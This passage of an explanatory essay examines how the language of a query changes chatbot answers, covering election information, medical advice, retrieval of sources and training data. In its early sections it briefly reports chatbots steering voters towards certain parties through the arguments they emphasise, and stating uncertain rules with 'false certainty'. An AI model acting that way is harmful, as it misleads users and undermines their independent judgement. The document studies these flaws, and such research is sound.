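The conditions also miss subtler favouritism. *Researchers* (2026), a University of Copenhagen news article, describes tests of chatbots as voting advisers in Denmark. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some models never made the Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. Stephanie Brandl, one of the researchers, explains that a chatbot can lean towards a party through the arguments it emphasises, without openly telling anyone how to vote. Such an answer might mention every party and attribute every argument. Researchers would have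 to compare many answers to notice the pattern, which a voter who sees only one answer cannot do.

### Wrong and incomplete answers

Some differences between answers in different languages are errors rather than differences of view. In June 2026, Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave the date of that year's American elections as 4 November instead of 3 November. No informed group believed the later date was correct.

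The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, asked six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten American states, in English and in Spanish, with web search switched on (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). Analysts compared the 1,800 answers with reference answers from official sources. They judged 71 percent of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55 percent of the Spanish ones.

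About 64 percent of that drop came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed. Some omitted a deadline, and others didn't mention provisional ballots, which people can cast when they lack the required identification. The share of outdated or false answers also rose, from 12 percent in English to 18 percent in Spanish. One of the largest gaps was for the question "Can I vote by mail?" In Spanish, 42 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

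With 900 answers in each language, the standard error of the overall gap is about 2 points, so chance can't explain a 16-point gap. The figures for single models are less certain, because each model answered only 150 questions per language, once each. DeepSeek V4 Pro's drop from 64 percent to 40 is still well beyond chance, but GPT-5.5's drop from 89 to 82 is less than two standard errors. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or a history of disputes, so they expected more mistakes there than in the country as a whole.

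These answers were worse in Spanish, but they didn't express a different view. Every question named a state, and a Spanish speaker in Texas votes under the same rules as an English speaker there. The models also cited a similar mix of government and other sources in both languages. Adding more viewpoints wouldn't help these voters, who need the missing deadline. Part of the problem may be that the models sometimes didn't search at all. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were.

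The researchers tried five further questions per state that contained a false or misleading claim, for example about voting by noncitizens. The gap nearly vanished on these questions, with the models refuting the claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the models could draw on the work of journalists, who had already checked many of these claims. A year earlier, however, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots produced more false claims in Spanish, Russian and Chinese than in English (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). The failure rate in Russian and Chinese was over 50 percent, although that figure includes refusals to answer. The audit covered news topics, where a false claim in Russian or Chinese may come from state-controlled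 media, so it is harder than with the voting questions to tell low quality from a different view.

Whether an answer is incomplete or states one view as the truth, the user has no way to see that something is missing. De la Fuente and colleagues describe a pattern of "false certainty", in which models gave definite answers although the rule had exceptions or had recently changed.

### What if a common view is false?

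The definition of language bias is open to an objection:

1. People who write in different languages often hold different views on the same question.
2. An answer has language bias if the query language makes its mix of views depart from the reference distribution.
3. The reference distribution records how common each view is, or gives each language equal weight. It doesn't record which views are true.
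4. Some common views are false.
5. Therefore an answer can be free of language bias and still mislead, and an accurate answer can count as biased.

After Santos-Dumont's flight, the French engineer Clément Ader announced that he had flown about 300 metres in 1897. The French war ministry had kept a report on his trials, which discredited the claim when the ministry published it in 1910. If half of all French pages on the subject still repeated Ader's claim, an answer that gave it space in proportion to those pages would be less accurate than one that ignored them. Averaging across languages doesn't help with numbers either. When Steinert and Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in airstrikes, its figures were higher than those in press reports in both languages, so their average would also have been too high.

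A relativist could reject the fourth premise and hold that a statement is true or false only relative to a culture. But this would also remove the main complaint about language bias, which assumes that people asking in different languages are asking about the same world. If "Popov invented the radio" were true in Russian and "Marconi invented the radio" were true in English, neither answer would mislead anyone.

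A better reply is that reporting a view differs from endorsing it. "Ader flew in 1897" is false, but "Ader claimed to have flown in 1897, and the war ministry's report contradicted him" is true in every language. An answer can therefore tell readers about a false view without saying anything false. On this reading, the reference distribution is a standard for which views readers should be able to find out about, and evidence determines how far the answer should support each one.

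The reply removes the contradiction but leaves two practical problems. First, readers may take the mere mention of a view as a sign that experts still take it seriously. When the evidence points clearly one way, the answer therefore has to include what the evidence shows, as the sentence about Ader does, and not just that "some people believe" otherwise. Second, no answer has room for every false belief, so it makes sense to include only those that the user has probably met already or that explain why sources disagree.

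Setting out the main accounts and saying who holds them works better for questions about values or definitions. No ministry report could settle what liberalism really is, for example, so an answer of this kind gives readers most of what they could ask for.

### Should medical answers follow the language?

Researchers who test medical chatbots disagree about whether answers should stay the same across languages. According to Bui and colleagues, many tests use questions and answers translated from one language into others, and count any departure from the original answer as an error. This can penalise good local advice. In one case they cite, a chatbot for women in India lost marks for dietary guidance that didn't match a list of fish on the American market.

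Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether the language of a question should influence the answer. Of these, 170 were in medicine, 121 in natural language processing (the field that builds language software) and 57 in anthropology. For medical questions, one option was that language should have no influence and the answer should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The other was that language is part of cultural identity, so the answer should refer to medical practice in the language's culture.

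At least 75 percent of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. Averaged over the three countries, 61 percent of the language researchers and 54 percent of the medical professionals wanted the same answer in every language. Among the medical professionals, support for a single answer was 65 percent in Germany, 53 percent in Spain and 43 percent in the United States.

The forced choice probably exaggerates the disagreement. Under the second option, a Turkish speaker in Berlin would hear about medical practice in Turkey but then see a doctor in Germany. Neither option bases the answer on the country where the patient lives. The most common theme, raised by 13 of the 44 people who left a relevant comment, was to keep the medical content fixed and adapt only how a model communicates it. Another eight objected that language and culture are different, and seven warned that adaptation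 could introduce harmful bias.

Bui and colleagues also had 11 open models answer the survey while playing the same professionals. The simulated medical staff chose a single answer for all languages 84 percent of the time, far more often than real staff did, so developers can't use models as a substitute for asking people. But asking people for their opinions doesn't show which approach leads patients to better decisions, and the researchers found no study that had tested this in their review of earlier work.

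### Warmer in Hindi, stricter in Russian

A model may present the same facts differently from one language to another. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations with three versions of its model Claude in 20 languages, all involving subjective tasks such as advice or feedback. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation, and the researchers combined the labels into four scales. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

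Claude's answers varied most by language on a scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often used humour and praised people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

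The company says it isn't yet sure how much of this variation is desirable, since languages have different conversational norms. In the business plan example, a model can reasonably deliver criticism more gently in one language than in another, but if the business will run out of money in six months, both people need to know. The study doesn't show how often the warmer answers left out such a problem, because it compared different conversations rather than the same request in 20 translations. Claude may also apply a label such as "warmth" more readily in some languages, which would affect the comparison.

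### How much people rely on the answers

The harm from an unattributed view depends on whether people believe it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this with hard geography questions. They recruited people who spoke English and also French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

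When the opening words expressed strong certainty, people relied on the answer about 65 percent of the time on average. The rate was 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German, 66 percent in English and 79 percent in Japanese. The researchers separately measured how often models were wrong when they sounded certain, and multiplied the two rates:

risk = P(person relies on a confident answer) × P(confident answer is wrong)

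For GPT-4o, this gives about 7 percent in English (0.66 × 0.11) and about 12 percent in Japanese (0.79 × 0.15). GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, which should have made people more careful, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge so often that "I think" is a weaker warning.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Each question had one correct answer, so the experiment didn't test contested views directly. It still suggests that a phrase like "some historians think" may not have the same effect after translation. An earlier study that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely on plain statements, with no words about certainty, even more than on emphatically confident ones. An answer that states a view as the truth is usually worded this plainly.

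Britain's AI Security Institute found that British voters who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as those who used search engines. This is somewhat reassuring, since the institute notes a common worry that voters who switch to chatbots will end up with narrower views. But a finding about British voters is limited evidence about users who get different answers in different languages. A person can also learn many correct facts about an issue and never hear one side of it.

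A default view can influence what people write as well as what they believe. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write, in English, an email requesting leave and short texts about their favourite food, festival and public figure. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

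With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. The Indians moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the Americans moved towards theirs, though both shifts were small. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions described the worship of the goddess Lakshmi, while texts with suggestions more often mentioned sweets, gifts and family gatherings. A program that guessed the writer's country from the email alone was right 83 percent of the time without suggestions and 60 percent with them, so the texts became more alike in more than their choice of food or festival.

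The evidence that people changed their actual choices is weaker. Three of the 36 Indians who received suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, while none of the 24 without suggestions did, and the share who chose Christmas barely differed between the groups. Everyone wrote in English, so the query language can't have caused any of these effects. They came from the model's default view, which Indian writers could partly overcome by typing enough to make the context clear.

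## How the language of a query selects the sources

The language of a query can affect which documents a retrieval-augmented system fetches and which of them the model bases its answer on. Suppose somebody asks when Cinnamoroll, a Japanese cartoon dog, got an official YouTube channel. A Japanese page gives the date as 3 March 2023, and an English page gives 7 April. If the system fetches only pages in the language of the question, the model never receives the other date. If it fetches both pages, the model still has to pick one date or mention both.

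The two effects multiply:

P(answer follows a page) = P(system fetches it) × P(answer follows it | system fetches it)

If an English question retrieves the Japanese page 40 percent of the time, and the model gives that page's date in a quarter of those cases, 10 percent of the English answers will contain that date. Retrieving the page every time would raise this to only 25 percent if the model still gave its date in a quarter of cases.

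### How a page in the same language can outrank a better one

Systems that search across languages used to depend on translation. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), a study of AI agents that search multilingual collections, describes a move to shared embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text. Ideally, a Hindi sentence and its English translation get nearly the same vector. The system computes the document vectors in advance and a new vector for each question. It then ranks the documents by cosine similarity, the measure that Luo and colleagues applied to word counts, and passes the top few to the language model.

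In practice, a vector also reflects the language of the text. Developers usually train the network on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, adjusting it to bring each pair's vectors closer. If both texts in most pairs are in the same language, the network can learn to use a shared language as a clue that two texts belong together.

A small example shows the effect on a ranking. Give each text four numbers, two for its subject and two for its language, and let w stand for how strongly the vector reflects language:

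- English question about a festival's date: (1, 0, w, 0)
- Hindi page that gives the date: (1, 0, 0, w)
- English page about the festival's food: (0.6, 0.8, w, 0)

The question has a similarity of 1 / (1 + w²) with the Hindi page and (0.6 + w²) / (1 + w²) with the English page.

| w | Hindi page with the date | English page about food | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Hindi |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Hindi |
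| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | English |

The English page ranks higher once w² exceeds 0.4, although it doesn't answer the question. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one represents the language, but the same thing happens if texts in one language share a direction. The cut-off magnifies the effect, because a page that narrowly misses the top few has no influence on the answer.

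### Invented documents in five languages

Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024), in *Faux Polyglot*, measured the two steps separately. They invented a festival on a fictional planet and a war between two fictional regions, so that no model could have learned about either in training. Each subject had two sets of documents. The festival sets contradicted each other on some facts, and each war set took one side. Machine translation then produced versions in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, for 170 documents in total.

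For the search step, the researchers ran 43 questions in each of the five languages through eight embedding models. On average, 68 percent of the top ten documents were in the language of the question. Every document existed in all five languages, so ranking by meaning alone would have given about 20 percent.

They also converted each similarity into a z-score, which expresses how far a document lies above or below the average for that question:

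z = (similarity − average similarity) / standard deviation

Documents in the query language averaged 1.03 and the others −0.25. The type of question made no difference.

When no document matched the language of the question, the language favoured next depended on the embedding model. OpenAI's newer embeddings favoured English documents for German, Chinese and Hindi questions, while an older OpenAI model favoured Arabic ones. Two Voyage models favoured Arabic documents for questions in every other language. Arabic's share of the web is unlikely to explain this, so the fallback at this step looks more like a quirk of each model's training than a general preference for English.

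For the second step, Sharma and colleagues skipped the search and gave language models two documents, one from each set, in various combinations of languages. To determine which document an answer followed, they compared it with answers based on each document alone. On average, 42 percent of answers followed the document in the query language and 30 percent followed the one in another language. Under 9 percent drew on both, and the rest matched neither.

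The preference depended heavily on the question:

| Type of question | Followed the document in the query language | Followed the document in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Broad question about the festival | 57% | 25% |
| Fact on which the documents contradict each other | 35% | 12% |
| Fact that only one document contains | 41% | 40% |
| Choice between two contradictory facts | 29% | 28% |
| Neutral question about the war | 45% | 34% |
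| Question that favours one side in the war | 43% | 36% |

The preference almost disappeared when a question asked for a fact that only one document contained, or when it named both competing facts. (Only three test questions named both, so that result is weak.) But people new to a subject tend to ask broad questions, and those showed the largest gap. To ask directly for the fact in the foreign document, they would already have to know that it might exist.

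When neither document was in the query language, the answers followed English documents most often, in 49 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent for German, 42 for Chinese, 41 for Hindi and 40 for Arabic. The gap between Hindi and Arabic is no larger than random error. Sharma and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a preference for languages with more training text, but translation may explain part of it. They wrote the documents in English first, translated the models' answers back into English and scored them against English references, so a fact that had passed through Hindi or Arabic had more chances to lose the expected wording.

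The experiment used models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and a search step that relied only on cosine similarity. Many systems add a second model that reorders the results, which could weaken or strengthen the preference.

### Missing facts and conflicting facts

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, repeated the second step with newer models and real Wikipedia articles. They looked for facts that editors had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali edition since 2020 but that were missing from the English article on the same subject. They used these facts to build WALDO, a set of about 12,000 question pairs. Each pair asks for one fact twice, once in English and once in the source language, meaning the language of the article that contains the fact.

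The models received both articles in random order, and the researchers changed only the language of the question. In the first test, they used the real English article, which did not mention the fact. In the second, another AI model had added a false version of the fact to the English article. The YouTube dates for Cinnamoroll come from this second test, where 3 March is from the Japanese article and 7 April is invented. In other examples, the AI model changed a broadcaster from TV Tokyo to Nippon TV and the place of a Scottish train accident from Stonehaven to Inverness.

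Ki and colleagues wanted the answers to come from the articles and not from memory. For each of the eight models, they therefore kept only facts that were more recent than its training text and that it got wrong without the articles. This left 5,129 pairs for GPT-4o but only 968 for GPT-5.5. They then measured how often each model gave the original fact:

agreement(L) = 100 × (answers to questions in L that give the original fact) / (questions)

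agreement gap = agreement(source language) − agreement(English)

The table shows the average gap over the five languages, in percentage points. A gap of zero means the language of the question made no overall difference, and a gap of 100 would mean the model always gave the original fact when asked in the source language and never when asked in English.

| Model | English article lacks the fact | English article contradicts it |
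|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 68.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.3 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 12.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15.9 | 69.0 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 18.2 | 52.3 |

With the real English article, GPT-5.5 found the fact about 99 percent of the time when asked in the source language and 98 percent when asked in English. When the English article contained a false version, it found the original fact 90 percent of the time in the source language and 21 percent in English. So in at least 68 of every 100 question pairs, it found the original fact when asked in the source language but not when asked in English.

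### Why better models pass one test and fail the other

When only one article contains the fact, the model has to recognise that a Korean passage answers an English question and put the answer into English, without choosing between accounts. Larger models do this better, as the first column of the table shows. The three small models sometimes missed the passage when it wasn't in the same language as the question, even Aya Expanse, which its developers had trained specifically on many languages.

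When the English and source-language articles give conflicting answers and both are clear and plausible, a model that can read both still can't tell from the texts which is right. In most cases, the model chose the article in the language of the question. GPT-5.5 cited the source-language article in 90 percent of its answers to source-language questions and the English article in 80 percent of its answers to English ones. The language of the question had nearly as large an effect on its choices as on those of Llama-3.1 8B, a far weaker model, so better reading ability doesn't seem to have reduced the preference.

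*Faux Polyglot* found the same pattern. When only one of the two documents contained the fact, models used it about equally well whether or not it was in the query language. When the documents contradicted each other, models clearly favored the one in the query language. The effect is larger in WALDO, but the two studies used different models, documents and scoring, so the difference doesn't show that the preference has grown.

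Ki and colleagues tested whether something other than the query language could explain the result. When they put the original fact in the English article and the false version in the other, the gap reversed direction in all eight models. GPT-5.5 gave the original fact in 20 percent of answers in the source language and 76 percent in English. When both articles had the correct fact, the gap nearly vanished for the larger models, so those models could answer equally well in either language. The researchers also added four pages from a live web search to 100 of the questions, and GPT-5.5's gap with conflicting articles was still 68 points.

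The cause inside the models remains unclear. The researchers tested whether the closeness between embeddings that distorts a search also leads the three small models to cite one article over another. Using each model's own embeddings, they found that how much closer a question was to the article in its own language did not reliably predict which article the model cited. The length and order of the articles and the cultural character of the topic explained little either. A small amount of further training greatly reduced the preference in these three models.

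### What the altered articles can and cannot show

The altered articles are well suited to showing cause and effect because they stayed the same and only the language of the question changed. The language must therefore have caused any systematic difference in the answers. In a comparison of real search results, the sources, topic and language all vary together.

WALDO measures what happens after the system has fetched two articles that contradict each other. The researchers created every contradiction, so the results can't show how often users will meet one. A gap of 68 points would affect about 1.4 percent of all questions if 2 percent of real questions led to such a conflict, and about a third if half did. Nobody can calculate the effect on ordinary users without knowing that rate, which probably differs greatly between topics such as chemistry and recent wars.

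The conflicts are also harder to resolve than many real ones. The AI that inserted them had instructions to match the article's style and change every mention of the fact, which removed the clues a careful reader would look for. Real sources often differ in date or authority, and a model might detect that one page is older or that only one cites an official report. Ki and colleagues also ran the commercial models without extended reasoning where they could, and the models might compare the sources better with it.

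The instructions to the models matter even more. The models had to answer in one sentence and cite only the most relevant document, which left little room to say that the articles disagree. When a conflict is unresolved, the best answer in either language would usually give both dates and their sources. A chatbot without these instructions might do so more often, so the experiment may overstate how often users see only one account.

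Finally, WALDO's questions concern names, dates, numbers and similar details, where at most one version is right, so it provides no direct evidence on contested questions such as what liberalism is. A model would probably favour sources in the query language on those questions too, as *Faux Polyglot* found for its invented war, but an answer can combine different views more easily than different dates.

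### AI summaries on Google and Baidu

Results from live services also depend on factors that these experiments leave out, such as the user's location and the service's ranking rules. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, studied the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. In May 2026 they submitted 120 common health queries to Google from each of 11 countries, and to the Chinese search engine Baidu for China. The topics ranged from diabetes to abortion and acupuncture. In four Asian countries they submitted the queries in English and then in a local language, without changing the location.

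| Location | Local sources, English query | Local sources, query in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

Google had the same information about the user's location in both columns, yet the share of local sources grew by a factor of 3.5 to 13.5. Abortion law differs from country to country, so an English speaker in Seoul may need Korean guidance, but will get few Korean sources with an English query. The preference for sources in the query language can therefore help people who search in the local language, while people in the same place who search in English are at a disadvantage.

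Zha and Chang describe the second language as the country's official or main native language, but they translated the queries only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The Malaysian queries must therefore have been in Chinese rather than Malay, the official language. They also identified local sources by the ending of the web address, such as .kr for South Korea, which misses Korean sites that end in .com. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health in seven languages, found that this method gives a serious underestimate. Spanish questions, for example, often led to Spanish pages on American government sites, which are in the user's language but not necessarily from the user's country.

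The same audit found that some services cited fewer sources of any kind outside English. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources per answer in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers cited none. Perplexity, an AI search service, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in all seven languages. Whether answers in a smaller language cite fewer sources therefore depends on how the company builds its product.

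Comparisons with Baidu are harder to interpret because the company, the country and the language all change at once. Zha and Chang found that Baidu's summaries were more supportive of traditional Chinese medicine than Google's American summaries, but also gave clearer safety warnings. Baidu often cited its own encyclopedia and other services, while Google's most-cited site was YouTube, which has the same owner. Some of the difference between a Chinese answer and an English one may come from these commercial ties.

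### Different sources can give similar answers

In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 real English search queries into Chinese and submitted both versions to the two search engines from Milan. Baidu produced an AI summary for 82 percent of the Chinese queries but only 4 percent of the English ones. Google produced one for about 97 percent of the queries in each language, so its summaries can be compared across the two languages.

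Google's Chinese and English summaries cited almost entirely different websites. Of 5,341 sites in total, only 179 appeared in both languages. The researchers express this as a Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of all items:

J = 179 / 5,341 = 0.034

Some of the mismatch is due to chance, because the summaries cited each site only about three times on average. The Chinese and English editions of Wikipedia also count as different sites, which is reasonable because their editors and content differ.

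The text of the summaries was much more similar. Li and colleagues used multilingual embeddings to compare answers to the same question, and found median similarities between 0.70 and 0.81 for the three pairings of Google in Chinese, Google in English and Baidu in Chinese. About two thirds of the queries concerned general knowledge, where Chinese and English pages are likely to agree. A change of sources alone is therefore weak evidence that users get a different account.

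Similar embeddings are also weak evidence that the answers agree. The software processed only the first 128 tokens of each summary, and two texts that differ in a single date or name can still get a very high similarity score. The Japanese and English answers about Cinnamoroll would look almost identical by this measure. Researchers would have to compare individual claims to find out how often the query language changes the facts given in live search.

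### A shared language does not guarantee local news

Japanese and Korean are closely tied to one or two countries, so a preference for pages in these languages also brings up local sources, but Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people in the region get news from their own country. The researchers wrote questions about 1,901 events in nine countries and submitted them to three search engines and four AI models with web search. They varied the language (English or the local one) separately from the location (the United States or the country of the event).

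When users asked in the local language from within a country, 41.3 percent of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the AI models. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic outlets averaged more than half of the results on every system. The share was generally higher in countries with more registered websites, so a question in Spanish about Peru may lead mostly to outlets elsewhere because Peru has fewer sites. All four AI models were from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may search differently.

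Kerche and colleagues also measured how varied the outlets were. They calculated the chance that two outlets, drawn at random from the answers to two different questions, would be the same. The inverse of this chance is the effective number of outlets, so a chance of 1 in 100 gives 100 effective outlets. Across all nine countries, Google's effective number was 76.5 for local users and 124 for people who searched in English from the United States. Spanish, Portuguese and French speakers may thus get a narrower choice of news about their own countries than English-speaking foreigners do, although the two groups differed in location as well as language.

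### The languages in which chatbots run their own searches

In 2023, Bing's chatbot mostly searched in the language of the question. Current AI agents can rewrite a question, search several times and switch languages. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 puzzles that need sources in at least two languages. In one, the solver has to identify a town from two clues. One leads to a church that the researchers' database names only in French, and the other to a clergyman it names only in Serbian. Each puzzle came in English, Chinese and a language related to one of the clues.

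Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 69.7 percent correct, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, with 33.8 percent. The researchers then traced where the failed searches went wrong, leaving out those they couldn't classify.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent stayed in the language of the question or fell back on English | 5.8% |
| It switched, but to a language that didn't help | 22.2% |
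| It used some of the necessary languages but not all | 37.8% |
| It used all the necessary languages but didn't find or connect the evidence | 32.3% |
| It came across the answer but didn't give it | 1.9% |

Agents therefore usually failed because they didn't know where else to look, and rarely because they stuck to the user's language. When the question was in a language related to one of the clues, only 13.5 percent of failures came from using an incomplete set of languages, compared with about 51 percent for questions in English or Chinese. But 34.3 percent came from switching to an unhelpful language, about twice the share for English or Chinese. These are shares of failures, not of all attempts, so they don't show which starting language led to fewer failures. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the related language.

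The agents had a strong reason to change languages, because the researchers had removed puzzles that a simple search in one language could solve. The agents also had up to six hours and 1,000 steps for each puzzle, and most ran at their highest effort setting. But a question such as "What is Buddhism?" brings up plenty of good pages in English, Chinese or Vietnamese, so an agent can answer it after one search, without a failure that would lead it to check whether pages in another language give a different account.

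## Why training mostly on English gives a model a default view

A chatbot that answers without searching often gives a British or American answer to a question that names no country, even when the user writes in another language. This default view probably has several causes. English dominates the training text, and the model stores much of what it learns in a form shared across languages. Developers then tune it on instructions and ratings that often start out in English. The model also tends to give the most likely answer and leave out the others.

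### The English share of the training text

OpenAI reported that 93 percent of the words in the training text of GPT-3, its 2020 model, were English. For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, the English share was 89.7 percent, as Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues note in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). German made up 0.17 percent and Chinese 0.13 percent. The full text was two trillion tokens long, so these small shares still came to 3.4 billion German tokens and 2.6 billion Chinese ones, which helps explain why the model could use both languages at all.

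Some newer open models are trained on a smaller share of English. *Apertus* (2025) presents a Swiss model whose developers drew about 40 percent of the training text from about 1,800 other languages. *MrBERT* (2026) reports 6.1 trillion training tokens, 67 percent of them English. MrBERT is a model that turns text into vectors for tasks such as search, not a chatbot, but its developers published a count for every language. For someone who writes in Irish, the ratio of English to Irish matters more than English's overall share, and that ratio can be very high even in a multilingual model.

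| Model | Language | English tokens for each token in that language |
|---|---|---|
| MrBERT (2026) | Spanish | 8 |
| MrBERT (2026) | German | 24 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | German | 528 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Chinese | 690 |
| MrBERT (2026) | Irish | about 6,500 |

The web accounts for only part of this imbalance. English is the main language of about 41 percent of Common Crawl's pages, so the developers' choice of sources and filters must also matter.

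Outsiders can't check the mix of languages used to train many of the most widely used models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including the language composition of the training text. The average total was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half, although anyone can download their models. A low total doesn't prove that a company keeps its language mix secret, but training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also reports that companies tended to score poorly on the group of questions that includes language composition.

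English training text includes Indian newspapers and Nigerian forums, as well as American writing about other countries. The proportion of English in the training data therefore shows which language the model was trained on most, but it doesn't measure how much of the text is American, and it is a weaker guide to whose customs and opinions the text contains.

### English inside the model

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. After the last layer, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

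P(token) = e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Wendler and colleagues applied this final step to vectors from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. This roughly shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. They gave Llama 2 a short list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with *fleur* ("flower"), so that the correct next word was its Chinese translation.

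In tests of this kind on the largest version of the model, the first 40 of the 80 layers favoured no particular word. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word had a higher probability than the Chinese one, although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 works with concepts that aren't words in any language, but that lie closer to English words than to others because so much of its training data was English. They think it is too simple to conclude that the model translates the question into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Most of each middle-layer vector has little to do with the next word, so the logit lens misses much of what the vector contains.

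That explanation combines two claims, that languages share concepts inside the model and that the shared concepts lean towards English. The evidence for the first is stronger. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. In each language, the same features (patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts) were active for smallness and for opposites, and the model then answered in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

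Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether sharing depends on English. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up anything from 90 to 20 percent of the text. For each feature, they calculated the share p of its activity that occurred in each language, and combined the shares into a score:

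H = −(sum of p log p over the five languages) / log 5

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern appeared with every mix of languages, and also in a model trained on the other four languages with no English. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which languages start apart, come together and separate again.

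The lean towards English varies more. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that it was strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. The logit lens assigned a lot of probability to English, but English was much less dominant when the researchers instead compared middle-layer vectors with the typical vectors for each language. The impression that a model "thinks in English" therefore comes partly from how some models work and partly from the logit lens.

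*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model's internal states are most similar to those for English when it works in languages with plenty of training text, and suggests that these states converge on an English-centred route. But they might be similar simply because the model handles all of these languages well, without English being at the centre.

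### Why sharing can spread a default

Suppose the training text contains 900 English passages in which people have cereal for breakfast and 100 Japanese passages in which they have rice and soup. Let s be the weight that a passage in one language has for a question in another, from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (full sharing). For a Japanese question about breakfast, the weight behind cereal is then 900s and the weight behind rice is 100:

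share of cereal = 900s / (900s + 100)

| Sharing (s) | Share of cereal in Japanese answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 90% |

Cereal becomes the more likely answer when s exceeds one ninth. With 600 English passages and 400 Japanese ones, s would have to exceed two thirds for that to happen. Real models don't add up passages this way, but the example shows why sharing is both useful and risky. If the 900 English passages were about chemistry, a high s would give Japanese users access to facts that the Japanese text lacks.

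*Double Trouble* (2026) supports the idea that associations cross between languages. It compared models trained only on English with matched models that had also learned a second language, looking at how each model arranged English concepts relative to one another. In all 32 comparisons, the second language changed the arrangement by more than English-only models usually differ from one another. This shows other languages influencing English, while the default view requires English to influence other languages. That could well happen too, especially when English has hundreds of times more text, but a different arrangement of concepts doesn't necessarily lead to a different answer.

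### Facts that stay in one language

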